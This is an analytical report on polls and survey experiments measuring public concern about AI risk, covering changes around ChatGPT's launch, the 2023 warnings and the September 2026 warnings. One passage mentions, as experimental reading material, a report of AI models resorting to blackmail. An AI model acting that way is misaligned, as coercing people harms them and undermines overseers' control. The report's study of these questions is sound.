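Quinnipiac also reported in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It gave no earlier figure for this question. Roser concludes that most Americans believe AI poses a risk to human survival. That goes slightly beyond the answers, because "somewhat concerned" can mean anything from really expecting danger to feeling mildly uneasy about something one thinks very unlikely.

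### YouGov's reports of rising concern

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of Americans conducted from 18 to 21 September, with tables covering 1,401 registered voters. In the poll, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise reports growing worry after a week of warnings. Concern was already high in an earlier December YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults. It found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. The share who were very concerned had much more room to rise than the total share who were concerned.

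These reports give limited support to the Reuters/Ipsos rise. Three of the four results point upwards, and Quinnipiac's points down. If opinion had not changed, each poll would still be about as likely to rise as to fall, and at least three of the four would rise by chance about 31% of the time. Pollsters are also more likely to write about a question when the answers have changed. Concern that is "rising quickly" may have been rising for months before September.

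YouGov may have the data for a better comparison. YouGov (2026) included questions on AI in a poll of 1,559 adult citizens from 25 to 27 July, about six weeks before Pachocki's post. If YouGov repeated any of those questions in September, its results would show what changed between the two dates. The comparison should use only the registered voters in the July sample, since unregistered people may follow the news less and have different views on AI.

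### Levels that look like changes

Several other polls in September found widespread concern, which alone doesn't show that concern had grown. Landymore reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% thought the risk very small or zero. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development, and 26% thought that industry leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. According to the headline, most Americans are "now" terrified, but the article includes no earlier figure.

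CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development slowed rather than stopped. Quinnipiac similarly found that 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Despite the news about AI agents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% about agents doing harm autonomously. The warnings had apparently not persuaded most people that loss of control was the main danger, though these figures don't show whether the 33% was an increase.

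The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. As Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In May, before the incidents, 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

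Another early figure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. These polls, together with two already mentioned and a Fox News poll from December 2025, could be paired to tell almost any story:

| Subject | Earlier poll | Later poll | Apparent change |
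|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, September) | −7 |
| AI is bad for society, or has a negative impact on it | 39% (Reuters/Ipsos, September) | 57% (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | +18 |
| Extinction from AI is likely, or a high risk | 27% (The Argument, May–June) | 33% (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | +6 |
| Safety matters more than speed or leadership | about 80% (Fox News, December 2025) | 73% (Reuters/Ipsos, September) | −7 |

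Two of these pairs suggest that the public became more worried and two suggest the opposite, but none of them measures change. The 18-point difference in the second row is the most misleading because Ipsos conducted both polls, only about three weeks apart. Nearly everyone in the October poll chose either good or bad, while half of the respondents in the September poll chose neither positive nor negative. Because the shares of neutral answers were so different, a large gap would be expected even if both questions had been in the same survey.

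### Data centres, jobs and the midterm elections

If the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series was real, at least three causes besides the new products could have contributed to it. Americans were arguing about data centres, which strain local resources and which many people blame for higher electricity bills. Companies were cutting jobs and citing AI. Candidates were also campaigning for the 3 November congressional elections.

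The dispute over data centres began well before September. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 44% of Americans opposed building more of them, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*. The page describes the 44% as strong opposition in one place and as strong and moderate opposition combined in another. By October, about two-thirds opposed new data centres, ABC News reports. Opposition seems to have grown a lot over the summer if the 44% includes moderate opposition, but it may have changed little if the figure covers only strong opposition.

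A grievance that builds over months should raise negative opinion gradually. If it rose by 1 point a month, as Quinnipiac recorded in the year to March, background causes would explain about 1 point of the rise between August and September. That would leave an effect of 2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6. A slower trend would leave more of the rise to explain, but sampling error adds much more uncertainty than the choice of trend. Pollsters could also check whether the rise was larger in areas with disputes over data centres, since the warnings were national news and should have had a similar effect everywhere.

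Fear of losing work was just as well established. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found in early June that 53% worried about AI costing them or someone in their household a job, with similar levels across age and education groups. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In Britain, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, and that a third thought AI could put their own job at risk.

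Someone who tells a pollster that AI has a negative impact may therefore be thinking of layoffs. In the October ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure systems, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The concern about hacking fits the summer's news, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Questions about specific dangers would help to separate these explanations. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. If Ipsos had repeated both questions in August and September 2026, a rise in the share expecting uncontrollable consequences, without a similar rise in concern about jobs, would have suggested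 that the warnings had affected opinion. If both had risen equally, jobs or a general dislike of AI would have been a more likely explanation.

The election campaign is harder to rule out, because politicians were responding to the warnings. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of Coxon's resignation that the United States could not pause because China would not. Some Democrats may have become more worried partly because Trump dismissed the danger. If so, the change would still be an effect of the September warnings in a broad sense, but the same warnings might have had a different effect under another president.

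Concern differed by party. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll measured opinion in September, not how it had changed, so it doesn't show that the campaign or the warnings produced this gap. The Reuters/Ipsos samples are also too small to compare how opinion changed within each party. The August poll included 357 Democrats and 324 Republicans, with a margin of error of more than 5 points for each party. With similar numbers in September, the polls could reliably detect a shift within one party only if it was about 11 points or more.

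It is also unclear how important AI was to voters before the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer called it a central issue in the midterms, but only 6% of voters in Jain's survey named it among their top two issues, and most of those who thought extinction was likely did not name it. Ipsos did not list AI as an answer when it asked in late August about the country's most important problem, and only 7% chose "other". Some people worried about AI may have chosen "economy, unemployment and jobs", the top answer at 22%. A campaign that had led few people to rank AI highly is a less convincing cause of a sudden rise in September, though it could still have contributed.

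Finally, Americans may have been growing more pessimistic in general. In the August poll, 69% said the country was on the wrong track. A September result for the same question would help check this explanation.

### October and the missing follow-up

An effect that disappeared within a month would matter less to politicians than one that lasted. The ABC News/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, shows that negative opinion was common a month after Coxon's resignation. But the same question hadn't been asked earlier, so the poll can't show whether opinion had stayed at its September level, returned to its August level or become even more negative.

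Further polls could also help show what caused the rise, depending on when it peaks. If the warnings caused it, it should be largest soon after 8 September, unless later news kept public attention on the subject. A rise caused by the election campaign would more likely grow until 3 November and then fade. Trump's meeting with AI executives at the White House on 29 September makes the two causes harder to distinguish, because it brought the subject back into the news.

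In November, Roser compiled five surveys that used random samples, and each found more negative than positive views of AI, whatever the wording. Four of the five had finished before the September warnings, which is good evidence that Americans already disliked AI on balance. Gallup (2026) had recorded a rise in pessimism as early as May. The warnings can at most have strengthened opinion that was already more negative than positive. None of the five surveys repeats a question from September, so they don't show whether that month's change lasted.

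A panel would give a more precise answer than separate samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two survey waves, but the second ended on 19 July, too early to measure any effect of the September warnings.

Larger repeated surveys could do nearly as well. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 4,767 people in November 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Two samples of that size, one from late August and one from late September, could have reliably detected a change as small as about 3 percentage points.

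## What long-running polls show between the events

To find out whether opinion also moves between events, pollsters have to keep asking the same question for years. Polls taken just before and just after an event can't show this. Our World in Data notes that few pollsters have done so. In the United States, Pew Research Center, YouGov and Gallup have each repeated a question since 2023 or earlier, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned largely the same people twice in 2026.

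If opinion jumps at events, these series should be flat for long stretches and change sharply when an event falls between two readings. If opinion drifts, the change should be spread over many readings. Yearly polls are only a rough way to tell the two apart, because a rise that happens in one week of March looks the same as one that takes from January to July if the pollster asks in December and then not until August.

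### Pew and the rise of 2023

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives every reading so far:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
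| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Of the 15-point rise in concern, 14 points came between December 2022 and August 2023. Steady growth from the first reading to the last would have added about 2 points in those seven and a half months. Chance can't explain the difference, because the standard error would be about 1 point even if the December sample had only 3,488 people, as the 2026 sample did. In the three years since August 2023, the share has stayed between 50% and 52%.

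This looks much more like a jump than a drift, but that one interval contains the spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and both of the 2023 warnings, so the series can't show how much of the 14 points is due to each.

Pew's first two readings nearly fill a gap in the studies of ChatGPT's launch, which did not have two waves from before November 2022 and so could not rule out a decline that was already under way. Pew took its second reading about two weeks after the launch, when few people are likely to have heard of ChatGPT, and concern was only 1 point higher than 13 months earlier. The dispute over Google's LaMDA and the arrival of image generators both came between those readings, with no visible effect on concern.

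Pew changed the wording of its question, which weakens this check. In 2021, it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. From 2022, it asked only about artificial intelligence. The older wording sounds fairly harmless, so if it had any effect, it probably lowered concern. In that case, the same wording in both years would have shown an even smaller rise, or a fall. The change could have hidden a rise before the launch only if the 2021 wording made people more concerned, which seems less likely.

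The 2023 rise was also fairly even across age groups. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). One might expect this pattern if something had reached the whole country at once.

It's harder to say whether people who heard more about AI changed their views more. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports a 16-point rise in concern among those who had heard a lot about AI and a 19-point rise among those who had heard a little. A difference-in-differences estimate from these figures would suggest that hearing more made people slightly less concerned, but it would be unreliable because the groups did not contain the same people at both dates. The share who had heard a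 lot grew by 7 points, to 33%, so some people who had heard only a little in December had heard a lot by August. Both groups had also heard something about AI, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, while the share who were mostly excited fell by 5, so most of the rise in concern did not come from enthusiasts turning against AI. Some enthusiasts may have moved to the middle while people in the middle became mostly concerned, but separate totals can't show how many people made each move.

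### What a flat average can hide

Pew's average did not change from 2023 to 2026, but the figures for groups within it did. The party figures below combine Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) with the 2026 results that Roser reports. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate because it relies on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts Republicans about 15 points above Democrats that year.

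| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | about 46% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

The change in an average is the sum of the changes in its groups, each weighted by the group's share of the population:

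change in average = Σ (group's share × change in group).

After 2023, concern rose by roughly 10 points in one party and fell by roughly 10 in the other, so the changes among Democrats and Republicans roughly cancelled out. The changes by age also cancelled out, with concern up 13 points among people under 30 and down 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

McClain and Park write that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while young adults' concern has kept climbing. This is true, but it omits the fall among people aged 50 to 64, who were only 6 points more concerned in 2026 than in 2021. The figures for each age group are less precise than the overall ones because the samples are smaller, but with 700 people aged 50 to 64 in the 2026 survey, a 12-point fall would be about five standard errors.

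The 2023 jump and the later drift therefore look like different processes. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and by about 13 among Republicans. Since then the parties have moved in opposite directions. An event that frightens people directly should affect supporters of both parties, as the events of 2023 seem to have done. A slow divergence fits better with people following their own party's politicians, particularly since the presidency changed hands in January 2025. In a Pew survey two months later, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans may have worried less because they trusted the people in charge, though Pew's yearly surveys can't show whether the divergence began before or after the election.

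Worry about jobs may explain why young people have become more concerned about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and their concern about AI rose by 16 points. But among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses rose by 3 points while concern about AI fell by 9. And although more Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, workers' concern about their own jobs has hardly changed. YouGov (2025) found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025. By spring 2026 it was 36%, according to YouGov (2026).

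### Concern that AI will end the human race

YouGov's series on human extinction starts with its poll of 3 April 2023, followed by one taken during the OpenAI board crisis. Later results come from YouGov (2024), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the June 2025 article, which also gives the March 2025 figure. YouGov has separately asked whether AI's effects on society will be negative.

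| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| Around the start of December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| April 2025 | – | 41% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | – | 46% |

Concern about extinction fell gradually in the twenty months after the pause letter, by roughly half a point a month and 10 points in total. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the interval for the fall is about 6 to 14 points.

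Concern then rose by 6 points between March and June 2025. If the March poll was about the same size as the June one, the margin of error for the difference is 5.7 points, which the rise only just exceeds. No event comparable to ChatGPT's release or the 2023 warnings happened in those three months.

YouGov says the share of respondents expecting AI to have negative effects on society "steadily increased" from December 2024 to June 2025. The readings from that period support this, but December 2024 was the lowest point in the series. The share had been 42% in March 2024, so more than half of the 13-point increase was a return to that earlier level.

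By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the standard error of the 19-point rise would be 4 points, so the rise is far too large to be chance.

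Here an average would conceal one-sided movement instead of opposite movements. Suppose that liberals are 30% of adults and conservatives 35%, and that nobody else changed. The national figure would rise by

0.30 × 19 − 0.35 × 1 = 5.4 points.

A warning that made one group much more worried and hardly affected everyone else could look, from this figure alone, like a small rise in worry among Americans in general. Part of the gap could also come from people changing their political label. If people who worry about AI became more likely to call themselves liberal, concern among liberals would rise without anyone becoming more worried.

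Other polls suggest that the division is older than the September warnings. In YouGov (2026), from May, 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. In Pew's polling, Democrats had overtaken Republicans by June. These polls asked about party rather than ideology, and about AI in general rather than extinction, so they can't show when the liberals' 19-point rise happened. They do show that similar political differences existed before people at the laboratories called for a slowdown in September.

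### "AI" and "a technology"

From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Forty-one percent were concerned, close to the 43% who had been concerned about AI in June 2025. Adding this figure to the AI series would make it look as if opinion had barely moved for eight months.

The two questions can't form one series, though, because the second should draw more concern. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. Nuclear weapons are also a technology, and in April 2023 YouGov found that 66% of Americans were concerned about them ending humanity. If people answered consistently, the figure for the second question would be well above 41%, unless fear of nuclear war had fallen sharply since then.

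People apparently worry more when a question names a particular danger. In the April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about any one of nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change or AI. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the general category that contains it. The 2026 survey also asked about smartphones, television and sleep, which may have led respondents to think of "technology" as everyday gadgets.

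Other wordings produce even larger differences. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, while in The Argument's, 27% thought extinction likely, a gap of 46 points. A 2-point change on an unchanged question is better evidence that opinion has shifted than this gap between two different questions.

Concern about extinction and general concern about AI can vary with age in opposite directions. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. On Pew's question about general concern that summer, 61% of the older group were concerned, compared with 42% of the younger group. This difference makes it less surprising that Pew's average stayed level between 2023 and 2024 while YouGov's fell.

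### Gallup, Annenberg and the months before September 2026

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good. It was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Another 52% said in 2026 that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and some of the changes probably come from people switching between that answer and the negative one.

The 8-point rise in the last year is well beyond chance if the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 sample of 3,270 people. All of the rise came before the summer's incidents. Young people's views again moved differently, with the share of under-30s who saw more harm rising from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 while the national share fell by 9 points. By 2026, the share among under-30s had reached 47%.

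The Quinnipiac University Poll shows a similar dip and recovery in worries about work. The share of employed Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. YouGov's figures on job worries stayed level throughout, so the evidence that workers became more afraid for themselves is mixed. Opinion of AI probably did worsen between early 2025 and early 2026, though no single event seems to account for it. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on good and harm also turned negative that year, and worry about extinction rose in YouGov's polling in the spring of 2025.

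For anyone studying the September warnings, it matters whether this decline was still under way. If it was, part of the 3-point rise in the monthly Reuters/Ipsos series would have happened anyway. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey is the best check, because 1,241 people answered both in February and March and in June and July. The last column follows the same individuals:

| | Feb–Mar 2026 | Jun–Jul 2026 | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Change within the same people (95% interval) |
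|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |

Pessimism about AI's impact did not grow in those four months, or grew by at most 2.3 points, about 0.6 a month. Quinnipiac's rate of 1 point a month in the year to March was therefore probably too high for the summer, and using it to adjust the September rise would remove too much. But Annenberg asked about the next ten years and Reuters/Ipsos about the present, so their trends may differ.

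Opposition to living near a data centre rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which shows that the survey could detect a large change. Expectations of AI hardly moved in either party, so a rise in one kind of hostility to AI is poor evidence of a rise in another.

Individuals' answers were less stable than the average. The correlation between people's expectations of AI's impact in the first and second waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people became more pessimistic and others less, and some of the movement was presumably noise from respondents who had no firm view.

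Annenberg may also have unused data on the July disclosures. It ran the summer wave in two parts, with 652 people answering from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July. If these are random halves of the panel, as the term "replicate" in the methodology suggests, comparing them would avoid the usual problem that late respondents are harder to reach than early ones. The comparison depends on how early in July the companies made their disclosures. Judging by the margins of error for the two halves, it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

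### Believing in a danger and ranking it

None of these series measures how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. In the poll that Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as a top issue.

Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI (2 / 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 / 73). These figures come from rounded percentages and could be off by a point or two, but they suggest that voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

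The poll's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Respondents could name only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third would count as not naming it. Some may think extinction is likely but distant, or doubt that politicians could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without having thought about the question before.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which was unpopular in advance, though polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If this is right, a shock could make AI much more important to voters while leaving belief in extinction at 27%, and a pollster who asked only about belief would record no effect. A warning could also persuade another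 5% of voters that extinction is likely without changing the list of top issues.

### Which events line up with a change

The table sets the two longest series against the shocks. Each figure is the change in percentage points between the nearest readings.

| Shock | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first two weeks | +1 (Nov 2021–Dec 2022) | no earlier reading |
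| ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4 and the 2023 warnings | +14 (Dec 2022–Aug 2023) | no reading before April 2023 |
| OpenAI board crisis | −1 (Aug 2023–Aug 2024) | −4 (20 Nov 2023–Mar 2024) |
| DeepSeek's R1 | −1 (Aug 2024–Jun 2025) | +1 (Dec 2024–Mar 2025) |
| Incidents and warnings of 2026 | no later reading | no published overall figure |

Only the events of early 2023 coincide with a clear break. No similar break appears around the board crisis, but the readings are too far apart to rule out a brief reaction. If the crisis had raised concern by 5 points and the effect had halved each month, about 0.3 points would have remained by YouGov's March 2024 poll and almost nothing by Pew's that August.

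DeepSeek's effect is slightly less clear. Concern about extinction rose by only 1 point between December 2024 and March 2025, but the share expecting AI to harm society rose by 6 points, which is about the margin of error. Donald Trump also returned to office in that period. The share expecting harm kept rising for months after DeepSeek had left the headlines, so a gradual recovery from an unusually low December reading explains the increase better than a jump in January.

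Whether the 2023 rise faded depends on the question. General concern about AI in daily life did not fade in Pew's average. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by about a fifth before it recovered, and Gallup's measure of harm fell by nearly a quarter. YouGov's use of volunteers does not fully explain the difference, because Gallup, like Pew, recruits its panel at random. Perhaps people stayed uneasy about AI in general because they kept encountering it at work and on their phones, while the extinction warnings of 2023 dropped out of the news. But YouGov and Gallup have no readings from before 2023, so their first figures may have been temporary peaks caused by the warnings or normal levels from which opinion later drifted down.

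## How event effects compare with effects in survey experiments

The long-running polls show one clear break, in the first half of 2023, and few signs of the later shocks. Survey experiments find effects more regularly. People who have just read about the dangers of AI usually give more worried answers than people who have read something else. The results differ partly because national polls include people who missed the news, and correcting for this narrows the gap in the one case where the data allow it. The remaining gap has several possible explanations, and there are also reasons to think that experiments understate the effects real events can have.

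### Reading about the dangers

The experiment that is easiest to compare with an event comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly tested whether human-like language about AI changes opinion. Betty Li Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science or AI between January and May 2026, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most were randomly assigned to read neutral explainers in one of two wordings, and the wording made little difference. But 97 of the 815, also chosen at random, instead read seven or eight pages of warnings from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

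Everyone rated AI's impact on society before and after reading, on a five-point scale. Among people who read the warnings, the average rating fell by 0.40 points. The paper tests this change against zero, but the random assignment allows a better comparison, with the people who read neutral explainers. Their average rating rose by 0.10, so the effect of the warnings is

−0.40 − 0.10 = −0.50 points.

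The published test statistics imply an interval of about −0.65 to −0.35, and an effect of −0.50 on confidence that testing can make AI safe. The reading test removed about 10% of the people given neutral explainers and 3% of those given warnings. This weakens the randomisation slightly, but not enough to explain an effect of half a point.

Comparing the groups also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, which the paper treats as inconclusive. However, the questions after the reading made stronger claims than the questions before it, for example that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell more in the other groups, by 0.35 points among people who read neutral explainers about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The warnings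 therefore probably made people more worried about losing control, relative to either group.

A smaller exposure also has an effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a few lines of text, and a control group read none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment (3,000 people) and 0.25 points in the third (4,800 people).

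The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the shorter scale, and the effect was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines probably changed answers, but the size of the change depends on the answer format. The question is also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader could come to think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking that it will.

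In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an experiment from October 2025 in which all 403 American participants read one-sentence definitions of 16 possible dangers, from deepfakes to superintelligence. A random half also read longer descriptions with examples. Their average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not significant, and Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference. Because both groups read the definitions, the result does not show that risk information in general has no effect.

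The data don't support a conclusion that firm. The published distribution suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 across people's average scores, which would give an interval from −0.04 to 0.32. That interval includes effects as large as those Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same width. Both groups also learned what the dangers were, so the experiment measures the effect of added detail, not of hearing about a danger.

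Some experiments find that beliefs change while behaviour doesn't. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, 482 parents read that AI tools can erode children's quantitative skills, and 511 formed a control group. Both groups initially thought that AI improved these skills, but the informed parents on average came to think that unrestricted use would harm them. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.43 standard deviations. The informed parents' demand for AI tools hardly changed, but they became more supportive of collective restrictions. Conclusions about the information's effect therefore depend on whether a survey measures beliefs, demand or support for restrictions.

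Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, measured willingness to act in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction was the least mobilising of the harms that people read about, with a score of 14 out of 100. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can persuade someone that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them want to join a protest. The trial also doesn't show what an extinction warning in the news would do. Social Change Lab's project page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the risk that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise people outside them.

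### Half an hour with ChatGPT

When ChatGPT launched, people could try it as well as read news about it, and one experiment isolates the effect of trying it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave 1,041 working-age Britons three tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email, judging two essays on universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The median participant took 28 minutes to complete the whole survey.

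In the control group, 49% agreed that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. In the ChatGPT group, the share was 10 points lower (interval 4 to 16). Support for government limits on some forms of AI was 8 points lower, from a starting level of 67%, and the share who thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks was 7.5 points higher. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted the opposite, that using ChatGPT would make attitudes more negative.

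Yet opinion of AI became more negative in Switzerland and the United States in the months after the launch. The two findings are compatible if few people had used ChatGPT and many had heard worrying news. In spring 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 Britons whether they had a ChatGPT account, and 16% did. If using it made each of them 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat, the share across the whole public would fall by

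0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points.

GPT-4 and the public warnings could easily have outweighed that.

The British experiment also helps interpret the Danish panel, where the estimated effect of using ChatGPT on the share who saw mainly benefits was either zero or about 14 points, depending on the method. The British effect on the most similar question was roughly halfway between these estimates, and its interval, from 1 to 14 points, covers nearly the whole range. This makes a small positive effect more believable, but the British respondents answered minutes after using ChatGPT, while some of the Danes may have first used it more than a year before they answered. The British question was also about AI products in general rather than healthcare.

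Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account. Haslberger and colleagues expect this made their estimates too small, because the control group had some idea of what ChatGPT could do. But 23% of participants said they never used their account, and leaving out the frequent users gave similar results. If familiarity had greatly reduced the effect, one might expect a larger effect among the remaining participants.

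### The talk at Harvard

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 falls between an experiment and a shock. People heard the argument from a real speaker in a public hall, but they had chosen to attend and listened for about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience themselves for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and matched before-and-after answers from 89 people.

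The median estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates how much people's estimates changed. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers represented each range by its midpoint, so the median could jump from 50% (the midpoint of 40% to 60%) to 70% but could not land in between. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

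The increase was largest among people who knew least about the subject. It averaged 12 points among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 10 among the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts the average fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answer. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the talk, so some people who found the argument striking may have concluded that they had known little about the subject before.

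Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was

(89 × 6.4) / 129 = 4.4 points.

Some of the rest may reflect social pressure, since people had just spent an hour with a speaker who argued for high estimates. There was no control group to show how much estimates would have moved without the talk. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes an earlier study with the same weakness, in which every participant received the same material between two sets of questions. A control group matters because the neutral readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment also changed their answers.

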